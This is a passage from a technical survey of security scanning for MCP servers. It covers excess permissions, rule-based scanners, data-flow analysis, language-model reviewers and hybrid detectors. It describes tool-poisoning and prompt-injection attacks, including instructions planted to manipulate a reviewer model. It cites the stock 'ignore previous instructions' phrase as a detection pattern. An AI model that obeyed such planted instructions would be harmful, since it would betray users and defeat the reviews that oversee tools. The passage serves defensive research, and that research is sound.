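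Xu also asked six frontier models to choose the grant with the least extra authority from a list that mixed minimal grants with larger ones. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures (operations, changes, services and administrative reach) and better on at least one. The models could therefore make a poor choice even when they picked a grant that was minimal by the formal definition.

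This complicates the formula G \ R. The operations a grant allows beyond the task, A(F) \ T, are always well defined, but some are unavoidable because the vendor offers no scope that fits the task exactly. Replacing a grant with a strictly smaller one removes avoidable excess. Choosing between the two BigQuery scopes only exchanges one kind of excess for another, and Xu recommends showing such alternatives to whoever approves the access. A vendor could also add a narrower scope.

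Requesting scopes one step at a time seldom leads to excess permissions, at least on Google's tables. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows, taking the narrowest minimal grant at each step, and the combined grant was also minimal for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases.

### How common excess is

Most surveys of MCP servers count powerful operations without checking whether the servers need them. Li and colleagues searched the source code of 2,562 servers listed on MCP Market for calls to sensitive functions:

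| Type of call | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network, such as opening a connection | 1,438 | 56.1% |
| System, such as starting another program | 1,237 | 48.3% |
| File, such as reading or writing | 613 | 23.9% |
| Memory, such as allocating it directly | 25 | 1.0% |

A weather server has to use the network, so a powerful capability isn't necessarily excessive. These figures measure how common such capabilities are, and they don't establish a minimum for how many are excessive. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, also report that servers often expose file access, network requests and command execution.

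In Li and colleagues' data, system calls appear in 45% of servers with at most ten GitHub stars and in 91% (43 of 47) of those with between 1,001 and 10,000. This may be because popular projects contain more code. Li and colleagues conclude instead that less popular servers are more aggressive, because they treat 1,837 as the number of sensitive calls from servers with at most ten stars. That figure must be the number of servers in the group, since the totals in the table add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers studied.

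Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 published MCP tools by what they do. Tools that change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending an email, make up 36.0% of published tools but 64.8% of downloads. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads measure what developers install, not what agents call, and Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download data. The trend still matters because an unneeded permission to change things can do more damage than an unneeded permission to look something up. *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools on internet-facing servers that offered to run shell commands without authentication.

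Ma and colleagues measured excessive permissions most directly. They started with 10,862 server records from two public collections and identified 272 repositories for servers that use relational databases, which store data in tables and take commands in SQL. They retrieved 254 of these (93.4%), and the other 18 were private or unavailable.

For each repository, the researchers compared the database rights that the setup material requested with the operations they could find in the code. They sorted both into three classes:

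| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Read | Retrieving data |
| Write | Adding, changing or deleting data |
| Admin | Changing the structure of the database, managing roles or having unrestricted access |

They recorded "documented over-provisioning" when the setup material specified a higher permission class than the visible operations needed. A server that requires a write account but contains only read queries meets this definition.

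By this rule, 207 of the 254 repositories (81.5%) were over-provisioned. Forty-seven explicitly called for a root account, a superuser account or all privileges, although the code in 31 of them only read data and added rows. One server recommended a superuser account although its code only read three tables of metadata.

The 81.5% figure could be too high because the comparison leaves out queries set only at runtime. Many database servers offer a general tool that runs SQL written by the model. If the researchers rated such a server by the few queries visible in its code, they underestimated the permissions it needs.

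The three broad classes, however, make the study undercount excessive permissions. A server that needs one table but uses an account that can read all of them has no excess permission under this rule. The study also covers the permissions that the documentation requests, and a careful administrator may grant fewer.

Ma and colleagues also found passwords or connection details in a valid format written into the code of 46 repositories (18.1%). Anyone who finds a working password in the public code and can reach the database can use all of the account's permissions without going through the agent.

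Excess permissions are common outside MCP as well. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Developers had granted them 538,390 permissions, but the study's analysis tool found that they needed only 1,896. Wildcards, which grant a whole group of permissions at once, inflate the first number, so the share of applications with excess permissions, 47.7%, is more informative. That share is well below the figure for database servers, though the two studies used different rules. Where developers set permissions for each function separately, 41% could still be removed, compared with 74% where one policy covered the whole application.

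## Scanning tool definitions and code with fixed rules

Li and colleagues counted network and file calls using the simplest form of static analysis, in which a program compares text with a list of fixed rules and reports every match. Rules take very little computation to run, and each alarm points to a particular line that a person can check.

A scanner can apply rules to a server's tool definitions, where tool poisoning happens, or to its source code, which determines what the tools can do. Definitions are easier to obtain. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* requests them from a running server or reads them from a saved file, and users can run its rule engine without the engines that rely on a language model or Cisco's own service. Source code is often unavailable for remote servers. Even when the code is public, the live server may run a different version or use different settings, as *Exposed by Design*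 points out.

### Matching the text of a definition

A keyword rule looks for an exact string, while a regular expression describes a family of strings, so one rule can cover several spellings. The manual for YARA, a rule language that comes from malware research, describes rules that can use both, along with raw bytes. Each rule ends in a condition that is either true or false. This one, adapted from an example in Cisco's *Advanced Features*, flags any tool that mentions a company's internal test servers:

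```
rule test_server {
    strings:
        $host = "staging.internal.example.com" nocase
        $api  = /api-(stg|staging)\.example\.com/ nocase
    condition:
        any of them
}
```

Suppose a developer releases a tool with the description "Looks up an order on staging.internal.example.com." The rule fires correctly, because customers' requests should not go to a test server. The developer corrects the tool and adds a warning to the description: "Looks up an order in the live system. Never use staging.internal.example.com." The rule fires again, although the tool is now correct, because the description still contains the hostname and the rule does not check for the word "never".

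Rules for tool poisoning have the same problem. A legitimate mail tool's description may warn the model not to treat message contents as instructions, and that warning shares much of its vocabulary with an attack. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) handles this with guards, which are exceptions that cancel a match, including one for this kind of defensive wording. A guard still checks only the wording, so it helps only with warnings whose phrasing its author foresaw.

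MCPInspect, the scanner built for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, generates its keywords by combining synonyms. Its developers took the stock phrase that tells a model to ignore previous instructions, split it into verb, adjective and noun, and listed synonyms for each. Ten synonyms in each position would give a thousand phrases. MCPInspect also flags labels designed to attract a model's attention, such as the word "important" in angle brackets. But the generated phrases all tell a model to disregard earlier instructions, and the MCPTox results showed that attackers have little need to do that.

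*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a published rule set misses by running Cisco's unmodified YARA rules on 142 tool descriptions. Of these, 48 were poisoned descriptions from MCPTox, and 94 came from public servers, mostly by well-known developers.

| | Rules flag it | Rules pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 10 | 38 |
| Harmless | 6 | 88 |

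Recall was 20.8% and precision 62.5%. Precision was this high partly because a third of the sample was poisoned. At the same error rates, a scan of 1,000 definitions, 20 of them poisoned, would produce about 4 correct alarms and 63 false ones, a precision of roughly 6%. The result applies to one version of one rule set, but *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) also found that Cisco's fixed phrases missed reworded instructions.

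The hidden characters that Rashidi described suit rules better, because a scanner can look for their codes without interpreting any language. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, lists four kinds to look for:

- tag characters, an invisible set that mirrors ordinary letters
- zero-width characters, when they appear inside words or in long runs
- controls that override the direction of the text
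- clusters of variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of a symbol

Some of these have legitimate uses. Persian spelling and many emoji, for example, require zero-width characters. A scanner therefore needs a threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms at the risk of missing more attacks. Cisco's scanner for skills (packages of instructions and scripts for agents) has three presets. The strict preset has lower thresholds for zero-width characters and produces more false alarms, while the permissive one raises the thresholds and switches off some rules, including a general rule for indirect prompt injection.

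People also hide text for innocent reasons. In the GitHub study, 3.4% of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments contained hidden text even after filtering. Nearly all of it was in HTML comments, which developers commonly use for notes and templates.

### Finding the tools in the source code

An agent has no way to run much of the code in a repository, so a scanner first has to find the functions that serve as tools. It looks for registration statements, the lines that declare a tool to the protocol software.

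In the easiest case, a Python developer writes `@mcp.tool()` directly above the function `get_weather`. The name, description and code are then all in one place. Other servers send every call to a single function, which checks the requested name and passes the call on, while the definitions sit in another part of the program. The scanner then has to match each definition to the right branch. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, examined 200 servers by hand to see which styles developers use:

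| How the server registers its tools | Python | JavaScript or TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration next to the function | 54 | 30 |
| Separate registration call | 1 | 14 |
| One function that handles all calls | 13 | 44 |
| Mixed, custom or unrecognised | 32 | 12 |

A scanner that handles only the first style would cover about half of the Python servers and under a third of the others. MCPInspect handles several styles. It converts each file into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and follows imports to find functions in other files. It misses tools that a program adds in a loop. Kraishan's scanner extracted 69,027 tool declarations, but from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories (32%).

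### Following a value from source to sink

The simplest code rule flags any call to a risky function, such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. These calls are dangerous if an outsider controls the input, but many are harmless because their input is fixed.

To find out, an analyser traces data through the program from a source, where outside data enters, to a sink, where a sensitive operation happens. It marks the outside data as tainted and passes the mark on to everything derived from it. Hou and colleagues illustrate this with a real server whose `fetch_html` tool downloads a web page for the agent:

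1. The agent's arguments arrive with the tool call and include a web address. This is the source.
2. The server checks that the address is well formed and copies it into a new object. The copy is tainted too.
3. The server passes the object through two helper functions. A tainted argument taints the parameter that receives it.
4. The second helper rejects private network addresses. The analyser records this check but keeps the taint, because the caller still chooses the address.
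5. The server sends a request to the address. This is the sink, and the analyser reports the whole path.

If a check like the one in step 4 is incomplete, a caller, such as an agent misled by a poisoned definition, can make the server contact machines on its owner's internal network. An analyser can also trace data in the opposite direction, from the downloaded page to the tool's output, to find places where strangers' text enters the model's context.

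Let F be everything that tainted data can reach from the sources, and let B be everything that can influence a sink. The candidates lie in F ∩ B. Hou and colleagues then discard paths with an effective guard, such as a strict list of permitted addresses. They use a language model instead of fixed rules to judge unclear cases.

Tracing real code is difficult, but the analyser found 30 of 32 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 8 for Semgrep, a widely used rule-based scanner. The paper is inconsistent about its own example, the `fetch_html` flaw. The text lists it as one of the two missed vulnerabilities, while the results table lists it as found.

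Across 15,452 repositories, the analyser reported 549 groups of suspicious paths. In a first review, the researchers rejected 216 of these, usually because the analyser had misidentified who controlled a value, even after tracing it. In 122 of the rejected cases, the user's input did not really control the target of the request, and in 53 the target was fixed or came from the server's configuration. The review eventually confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

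The study assumes that the server's developer is honest, which limits its use for detecting malicious tools. A weather server that sends a location to a forecasting service and a malicious server that sends a password to an attacker both pass input to a network request, so the data path alone is not enough to tell them apart.

*MCP-in-SoS* (2026) combines the analysers CodeQL, which turns a program into a searchable database, and Joern, which represents code as a graph. The paper adds 54 queries for Joern.

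### A census of the official registry

Kraishan ran one rule set over the code behind the official MCP registry and then checked a sample of the alarms by hand. The registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan could fetch code for 14,353 of them (66.3%), taking at most 40 files per repository and leaving out tests and demonstrations. The scanner applied 31 patterns in eight classes:

| Class | What the rules look for | Severity | Patterns |
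|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Instructions to the model hidden in a definition | High | 4 |
| Token passthrough | A caller's credential forwarded to another service | High | 5 |
| Command injection | Input that could run as a command or code | High | 5 |
| Unauthenticated exposure | Network access without a login | High | 4 |
| Over-broad authority | Access wider than necessary, such as a wildcard scope | Medium | 4 |
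| Insecure secrets | Passwords or keys handled unsafely | Medium | 3 |
| Unvalidated fetch | Requests to addresses the server has not checked | Medium | 3 |
| Unpinned dependency | Outside packages without a fixed version | Low | 3 |

Every pattern is a regular expression with guards that exclude defensive warnings, comments, names of environment variables and sample credentials from companies' documentation. The scanner does not trace the flow of data.

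It produced 4,719 findings on 2,183 servers (15.2%). On 1,599 servers (11.14%), at least one finding was of high severity.

Kraishan then drew 42 findings from each class that had any, at most one per server, and shuffled them so that the labelling standard would not drift between classes. One person labelled all 294 according to written rules and counted undecidable cases as false alarms. Of these findings, 165 were correct, a pooled precision of 0.56.

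| Class | Correct, of 42 | Precision | Observed share of servers | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned dependency | 39 | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Token passthrough | 33 | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Unauthenticated exposure | 30 | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Unvalidated fetch | 30 | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Insecure secrets | 16 | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Over-broad authority | 10 | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
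| Command injection | 7 | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

The pooled figure gives every class equal weight, although exposure affected 14 times as many servers as token passthrough. Weighting each class by the number of servers it affected raises the precision to about 0.68.

### Correcting the prevalence

The last column of the table comes from a simple formula:

corrected prevalence = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × precision of the class

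For command injection, the corrected share is 152 ÷ 14,353 × 7/42, or 0.18%, one-sixth of the raw figure. The corrected shares for exposure, token passthrough and command injection add up to 7.55%. They can be added because few servers fall into more than one class. The total is close to Kraishan's estimate that roughly 7.6% of servers have a high-severity problem, down from the observed 11.14%.

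Kraishan treats the corrected figures as lower bounds because the formula removes false alarms but does not add problems that the scanner missed. Another reason to treat them as lower bounds is that precision is measured per finding, while prevalence is counted per server. A server with three findings in a class has a real problem if any one of them is correct.

The scanner may have missed many problems. Kraishan also had 120 files without findings checked, and 2 of them (1.7%) contained a real problem, both cases of token passthrough. If the 120 were representative, the scanner would have missed problems in about 4,100 of the 248,817 files it scanned, nearly as many as its 4,719 total findings. With a sample this small, the true number could be several times higher or lower.

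### Why tool poisoning has no precision figure

The precision table omits tool poisoning because precision is calculated from labeled alarms, and the scanner raised none for it.

Kraishan reports no poisoning cases in 14,353 servers, with an upper confidence limit of 0.027%, and concludes that overt poisoning of the published kind is not present at measurable rates. That denominator is too large, because the poisoning rules apply to tool definitions, which the scanner extracted from only 4,238 repositories. Using that number in the same formula raises the limit to about 0.09%.

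Both limits also assume that the four patterns would catch any poisoned definition. The census could not test this because its sample contained no known cases. Cisco's rules, a different set, caught only 10 of 48 in Mattsson and colleagues' test. The zero result is therefore good evidence that crude copies of published attacks are rare in the registry's public code, but weak evidence about poisoning that is worded differently. The census was also a single snapshot, and Kraishan found that many servers change what they advertise from one version to the next.

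### Where rules work and where they fail

In the census, a rule's precision depends on how much of the problem is visible in the line it matches. When a server's package list names a package without pinning its version, that line is itself the problem, and 93% of those alarms were correct. Token passthrough is nearly as easy to see in the code, which takes a credential from the caller and puts it into an outgoing request.

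A line that matches a command-injection rule shows only that the program runs a command. Whether an outsider can influence that command depends on code elsewhere, perhaps in another file, and only 17% of these alarms were correct. Rules for over-broad authority have the same problem, because a wildcard scope looks excessive but the program may never enforce or use it.

Kraishan therefore recommends letting precise rules, such as the one for unpinned dependencies, block a software release automatically, and using data-flow analysis to check alarms about command injection or over-broad authority before a person reviews them.

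The low rate for over-broad authority (0.21% after correction) does not contradict the 81.5% that Ma and colleagues found among database servers, because the two were measured differently. Ma and colleagues compared requested rights with what the code does. The census rules can detect only access that looks too broad in itself, so they would usually miss an administrator account for a reporting tool.

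### A second design, based on Semgrep

The October 2025 study behind MCPInspect scanned code with ready-made Semgrep rules rather than custom patterns. It used the default rules for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, plus rule sets for security audits and leaked secrets. MCPInspect then compared the location of each finding with the tools it had extracted, to check whether the problem was in a tool's own code.

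The researchers applied it to servers from four public directories and flagged 833 as vulnerable. The share flagged ranged from 1.2% on MCP Store to 4.44% on mcp.so. They checked 41 of the 377 flagged servers from mcp.so by hand, counting an alarm as correct if a tool's parameter flowed into a dangerous operation without validation. Thirty-seven alarms were correct, a precision of 90.24%. In one confirmed case, a charting tool passed its input straight to `eval`.

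That is far above the 17% for command injection in the census, and the gap is too wide to be chance, even with samples of about 40. It is probably partly because Semgrep analyses the structure of code and MCPInspect connects each finding to a tool an agent can call. The studies also differed in whether they judged servers or single findings. The Semgrep study did not measure recall on known vulnerabilities.

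MCPInspect checked tool descriptions using its generated phrases and attention labels, which flagged 18 servers. Most were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching security. Five were apparently honest tools whose descriptions included instructions for the model to call another tool. One of these tools listed a user's emails, and its description included an instruction, labeled "important", to mark them as handled using a second tool. The rule had matched a real instruction, but one that served the user. The census may have found no such cases because it covered a different directory and excluded demonstration files.

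## Review of tools by a language model

MCPInspect's rule flagged an honest mail tool because it could match the label "important" but could not work out whom the instruction served. A language model can read the whole description and consider what the instruction is for. In model review, a scanner sends a tool's text or code to a model with a question and turns the answer into an alarm or a pass. Scanners ask three main questions:

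| Question | What the model receives | What it returns | How the scanner reaches a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the definition contain instructions foreign to the tool's purpose? | The tool's name, description and input schema | A safety score or a "safe" or "unsafe" label | It blocks tools with a low score or an "unsafe" label |
| Does the code do what the description says? | The definition and the code or data flows behind it | "Consistent", or a type of mismatch | It reports each mismatch, sometimes with a severity |
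| Is anything in this server dangerous? | Access to the repository or the live server | A list of findings with evidence | It removes doubtful findings and reports the rest for a person to judge |

### Reading the definition

In the earlier example, a unit converter's description contains a rule about email. A language model can notice that the rule has nothing to do with converting units, however the attacker words it. Cisco includes this kind of review in MCP Scanner. The review needs no source code, so it also works on remote servers.

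In *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (December 2025), Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues measured how much protection a second model adds. They built tools for searching, office work and system tasks, and gave each one a harmless and a poisoned definition. They tested GPT-4, DeepSeek and a model listed as Llama-3.5 with eight prompt styles, in more than 1,800 runs. To vet a call, the second model receives the user's request, the chosen tool and its definition, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". An "unsafe" label blocks the call and refers it to a person.

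They compared vetting with two other defences on poisoned tools, using GPT-4 as the agent:

| Defence | Poisoned calls blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 4.83 s |
| Signed definitions | 47.0% | 5.07 s |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 5.47 s |
| Vetting by a second model | 63.6% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 6.45 s |

Vetting helped more than fixed rules and added about one second, but more than a third of the poisoned calls still went through. The exact percentages are uncertain. A digital signature proves only that nobody has changed a definition since its publisher signed it, so it should do little against a definition that was poisoned from the start. The 5.8-point gain from signatures may therefore be noise. GPT-4 also blocked 60.1% of poisoned calls in the study's main experiment, far more than the 41.2% baseline here. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model may be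 a much better reviewer.

The study gives two conflicting false alarm rates for GPT-4. One table shows it blocking 10% of harmless calls, while another lists a false positive rate of 91.3%. The formula for the second figure subtracts the share of blocked calls from 1, which gives the share of harmless calls that GPT-4 allowed, so the true rate is probably around 10%. Neither figure measures the vetting step alone. Jamshidi and colleagues recommend running a vetting model in "shadow mode" first, so that a company can log its verdicts and count the false alarms before letting it block anything.

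### Comparing the description with the code

A harmless-looking definition can hide harmful code. Cisco gives the example of a tool that offers to validate email addresses but sends the user's whole address book to an outside server. MCP Scanner's behavioural code scanning, which looks for this kind of deception, would handle the tool as follows:

1. The scanner parses the server's code to find its functions and the calls between them.
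2. It treats every tool parameter as untrusted and traces data to and from sensitive operations, including through helper functions in other files. In the email validator, it would find the network request and the data that reaches it.
3. It gives this evidence to a language model, along with the tool's documentation.
4. The model judges whether the documentation accounts for what the code does. Validating an address is no reason to upload contacts.
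5. The scanner reports the mismatch with a severity level, which a developer can use to stop a release automatically.

Data-flow analysis can find a network request in a tool's code but cannot judge whether the tool should make it. A language model can judge that, but if it works from the code alone, it may miss a data path that runs through several files or report one that does not exist. Cisco's design gives the model the results of program analysis to interpret, but Cisco included no accuracy figures when it announced the design.

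Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often descriptions and code disagree. They define a mismatch as:

(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ is what the tool does for its user, and Ψ is the set of its side effects on its surroundings. The subscripts distinguish what the description claims from what the code does. One of the paper's examples is a weather tool that also saves the city to a history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The forecast may be exactly as described, but Ψ_act contains three effects that Ψ_claim does not. The condition on side effects allows a description to include an effect that never happens, but not to omit one that does.

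The program DCIChecker collects the function behind each tool, its helper functions up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares this code with the tool's name, description and schema. Its developers ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these, 2,170 had no description. Among the 17,030 tools it could check, DCIChecker found 1,907 mismatches (11.2%), and 35% of the servers had at least one.

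Most of the mismatches look like careless documentation. In the most common type, at 35.4%, the tool does less than its description claims. For example, a tool may be described as searching local and cloud files but only search local ones. Undeclared side effects, such as changing file permissions or uploading a user's query, made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools. The mismatches were also concentrated, with 183 servers accounting for 60.3% of them.

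A mismatch between a tool's definition and its code is therefore weak evidence of malice, and a tool can be unsafe even when the two match. For example, a definition may accurately state that the tool deletes every file. A poisoned definition can also describe its own tool's code accurately while adding a rule about someone else's tool, so a consistency check cannot replace a review of the definition.

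DCIChecker had a precision of 96.0% and a recall of 97.5% on 400 real tools that people had labelled. Semgrep flagged only 5 of the 197 mismatched tools, because its rules are written to detect unsafe code rather than misleading descriptions.

The recall figure is too high for the full collection, however. The researchers took 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches. In the full collection, the passed tools outnumber the flagged ones by about eight to one. If 5 in every 200 of the 15,123 passed tools are really mismatched, DCIChecker missed about 378. With 96% of its 1,907 alarms correct, or about 1,831, the recall becomes:

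1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

Because this estimate rests on only five misses, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 94%.

### Auditing a whole server

A model can also work as an agent that explores a server and decides what to examine, as in AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scanner audits a source repository in three stages. One agent works out what the project does, another looks for problems in the code, and a third reviews the suspected problems and removes false alarms. Within each stage, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching for a pattern, reads the result and decides what to do next. The program limits the number of steps and summarises older ones when the model's context fills up.

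The audit follows ten rules written in ordinary language, covering tool poisoning, shadowing, rug pulls, credential theft and other problems. Each rule defines a problem and lists the code patterns that suggest it and the conditions under which the model must not report it. Under all ten rules, the model should report only flaws that an attacker can trigger remotely. For example, if a program builds a command from arguments that its own operator typed, the model should ignore the problem or lower its rating.

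AI-Infra-Guard can also test a live server without seeing its code. The model reads the tool definitions, calls the tools with test inputs and examines the responses. It plants harmless markers in some inputs to see whether they leak. Because the model writes the hostile inputs itself, only the responses count as evidence. For example, an attempted database attack is a finding only if the response returns the contents of the database. The model can also check for tool poisoning this way, because the malicious text is in the tool definition.

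*MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025) describes McpSafetyScanner, an earlier design that divides the work among agents with different roles. The user gives it the configuration file that lists their servers. A "hacker" agent retrieves the servers' tools and works out how someone could misuse them. A "security auditor" agent searches the web and research papers for similar vulnerabilities and possible fixes, and a "supervisor" agent combines the findings into a report. In one case, the scanner correctly found that an attacker could use a file tool to add their own SSH key to the user's machine and log in remotely, and it recommended strict limits on file access.

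Each report took less than a minute on a laptop. Radosevich and Halloran call the scanner accurate, but their evidence is two reports on servers they had already attacked successfully. Those reports show that the scanner can find known problems in non-malicious servers, but not how many problems it misses or how often it raises false alarms.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) put AI-Infra-Guard through a harder test. The researchers generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and ran the scanner with GPT-4o. An alarm counted only if it identified the actual attack. The scanner did well on malicious launch commands and on harmful code in a server's startup routine or tools. It did much worse on misleading text, including poisoned tool definitions. This is disappointing because catching hidden meaning in text is one of the main reasons to use a language model. However,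 both the scanner and the available models have changed since 2025.

Each scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes. Auditing the 14,353 servers in Kraishan's census would cost about $7,200 and take about 100 days if the scans ran one after another. The cost is modest for a marketplace, but the audit takes too long to repeat easily whenever a server changes.

False alarms may be a bigger burden, because people have to check them. In *Hunt Them All*, a sweep of more than 19,000 MCP repositories by the security company Trend Micro, only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that AI identified were exploitable. That is a stricter standard than correctness, because a flaw can be real without giving an attacker a practical way to use it. Kraishan's census used the looser standard and found that 56% of the sampled alarms from fixed rules were correct. Even so, a team that treated every AI finding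 as urgent would spend nearly all its time on problems that nobody could exploit. Trend Micro found that checking in several stages reduced invented findings but did not eliminate them.

### How the question changes the verdict

Language models tend to go along with the assumption in a question. Shi and colleagues measured this effect by asking the same model about the same 400 tools in two ways. The direct question was whether the description and code were consistent, and the reverse question was whether they were inconsistent. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall:

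| Question | Mismatches found, of 197 | False alarms, of 203 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consistent?" | 93 | 4 | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| "Inconsistent?" | 197 | 53 | 78.8% | 100.0% |
| Both, with arbitration | 192 | 8 | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The direct question missed more than half of the mismatches, while the reverse question caught them all but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the consistent tools. DCIChecker therefore asks both. If the answers differ, even just on the type of mismatch, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the two explanations against the evidence. DCIChecker needed this third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools (38.25%).

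The researchers also tested 560 tools, half of which had mismatches they had created with a language model's help. When asked the direct question, the model reviewing the tools found 91.8% of these mismatches, nearly twice its rate on real tools. Artificial mismatches are evidently easier to spot, so testing a reviewer only on them would greatly overstate its reliability.

This experiment measured the effect of the prompt's wording, not whether the same prompt gives the same verdict twice. *When MCP Servers Attack* describes AI-Infra-Guard's results as unstable because they depend on a language model, but gives no figures for repeated runs. Running a review several times and taking the majority verdict should reduce random variation, but it would not correct a consistent bias. Asking the direct question ten times would therefore probably miss many of the same mismatches each time.

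Changing the model can also change the verdict. AI-Infra-Guard lets users choose their own models, so two companies could apply the same rules to the same server and reach different conclusions. Shi and colleagues used one date-stamped version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and set its temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. If a scanner records the model version and settings with each verdict, users can tell whether a new alarm might come from a change in these rather than in the server.

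### When the attacker writes to the reviewer

A model that reviews a tool has to read text that an attacker may have written to manipulate the reviewer. A file could contain an instruction to ignore a problem or declare the audit finished. The reviewer is therefore exposed to prompt injection, like the user's agent. Recognising the attack may not be enough to resist it, as Shaikh and Montaruli found with Claude Sonnet 5.

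AI-Infra-Guard protects against this in two ways. Its prompt instructs the model to treat files and tool responses as data and never to obey instructions in them, but models do not reliably distinguish data from instructions. The surrounding program adds firmer limits. Text from a tool cannot add tasks or end the audit, and the function that reads files rejects any path outside the repository. The auditor can also run shell commands, mainly to search the code. The whole scanner should therefore run in a sandbox, because unrestricted shell access would itself be an excessive permission.

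Starting a server to inspect it creates another risk. mcp-scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs, has to launch a local server to get its tool definitions, and *When MCP Servers Attack* points out that malicious startup code will have run before the scan finishes. AI-Infra-Guard avoids this risk when it checks skills because it reads their files without executing them.

### Ordinary instructions and missing context

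Tool descriptions are meant to influence the model. An honest description may explain when to use a tool, which tool to call first or what to do with the result. The reviewer has to decide whether such an instruction serves the tool's purpose, and it may wrongly flag one that does. Yang and colleagues report that over-reporting is the main failure of model auditors, which is why exceptions make up so much of each AI-Infra-Guard rule.

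Whether an action in a tool's code is suspicious can depend on the tool's purpose. A `.env` file often contains passwords and API keys. A tool that manages configuration has good reason to read it, while an unrelated tool probably does not. AI-Infra-Guard's audit of skills therefore compares each action with the declared purpose and returns "normal", "suspicious" or "malicious". The "suspicious" label is useful when the evidence is inconclusive.

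Some of the relevant facts are not in the server. A database tool's code, for example, does not show whether its password opens a test database or a company's customer records, what other tools the user has installed, or who will use the agent. McpSafetyScanner has some of this context because the configuration file lists a user's servers together. Trend Micro concludes that complex applications need human experts in the field and that nobody should leave the whole review to a language model.

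### Making findings easier to check

AI-Infra-Guard requires every finding to have a title, a description with evidence, a type of risk, a severity and a suggested fix, and it discards any finding that lacks one of these fields. This fixed format lets other software sort and compare the findings, but a model can still fill in every field of a false finding.

Code citations provide a better check on the model's claims. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a scanner whose prompts ask the model to cite the code behind its claims about what a tool does. Fixed checks of the code's structure and data types then filter the model's proposed findings. A reported finding must also outline how to demonstrate the problem and state the effect that would prove it, such as a new file or an outgoing request. The researchers count the finding as confirmed only after reproducing that effect in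 a sandbox.

A citation lets a reader quickly check whether the cited line exists and does what the model described. A false finding can still cite a real line, particularly when the danger depends on who controls a value elsewhere in the program. Reproducing the problem in a sandbox confirms the finding under those conditions, but it takes human work, and the server must be able to run there.

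## Running rules first and models second

Fixed rules take almost no time but miss reworded attacks. A language model can recognise many of those, but it often adds about a second to each check. A hybrid detector can run the two in sequence, so that rules stop the obvious attacks and the model sees only what is left. (Some hybrids work the other way round. In *Agent Smith in Action*, a model proposes findings and program checks filter them; without those filters, precision fell from 82.67% to 32.37%.)

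*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that runs three stages in sequence. It runs as a proxy, a program that reads the messages passing between the host and its servers.

1. **Rules.** Regular expressions look for shell commands, database attacks, sensitive paths such as `.ssh/`, attention labels, fake tool calls and references to unknown outside servers. A match blocks the item at once. This stage takes less than 2 milliseconds.
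2. **Classifier.** An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. MCP-Guard uses one called Multilingual E5 to calculate P, the estimated probability that an item is malicious.
3. **Language model.** If P is close to 0.5, a language model reads the item and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". It does not receive the classifier's score, so that an error in the second stage doesn't influence the third.

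Further training the embedding model for this task raised the classifier's accuracy from 65.37% to 96.01%. The training penalizes confident mistakes most. The penalty is −log P for an attack and −log(1 − P) for a harmless item, where P is the predicted probability that the item is an attack. An attack with a score of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30.

### The decision rule

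With the paper's values, the whole procedure is:

```
if a rule matches:        block
else if P ≤ 0.45:         pass
else if P ≥ 0.55:         block
else ask the language model:
    "unsafe"              block
    "safe"                pass
    "uncertain"           block if P > T, otherwise pass
```

T is a threshold, for which Xing and colleagues suggest 0.45.

The unit converter whose description contains a rule about email would get through the first stage, because the description has no shell command, sensitive path or attention label. If the classifier then scores it 0.52, which is too close to call, the language model reads it. MCP-Guard blocks the definition if the model answers "unsafe" and passes it to the agent if the model answers "safe". If the model answers "uncertain", MCP-Guard blocks the definition because 0.52 is above the 0.45 threshold.

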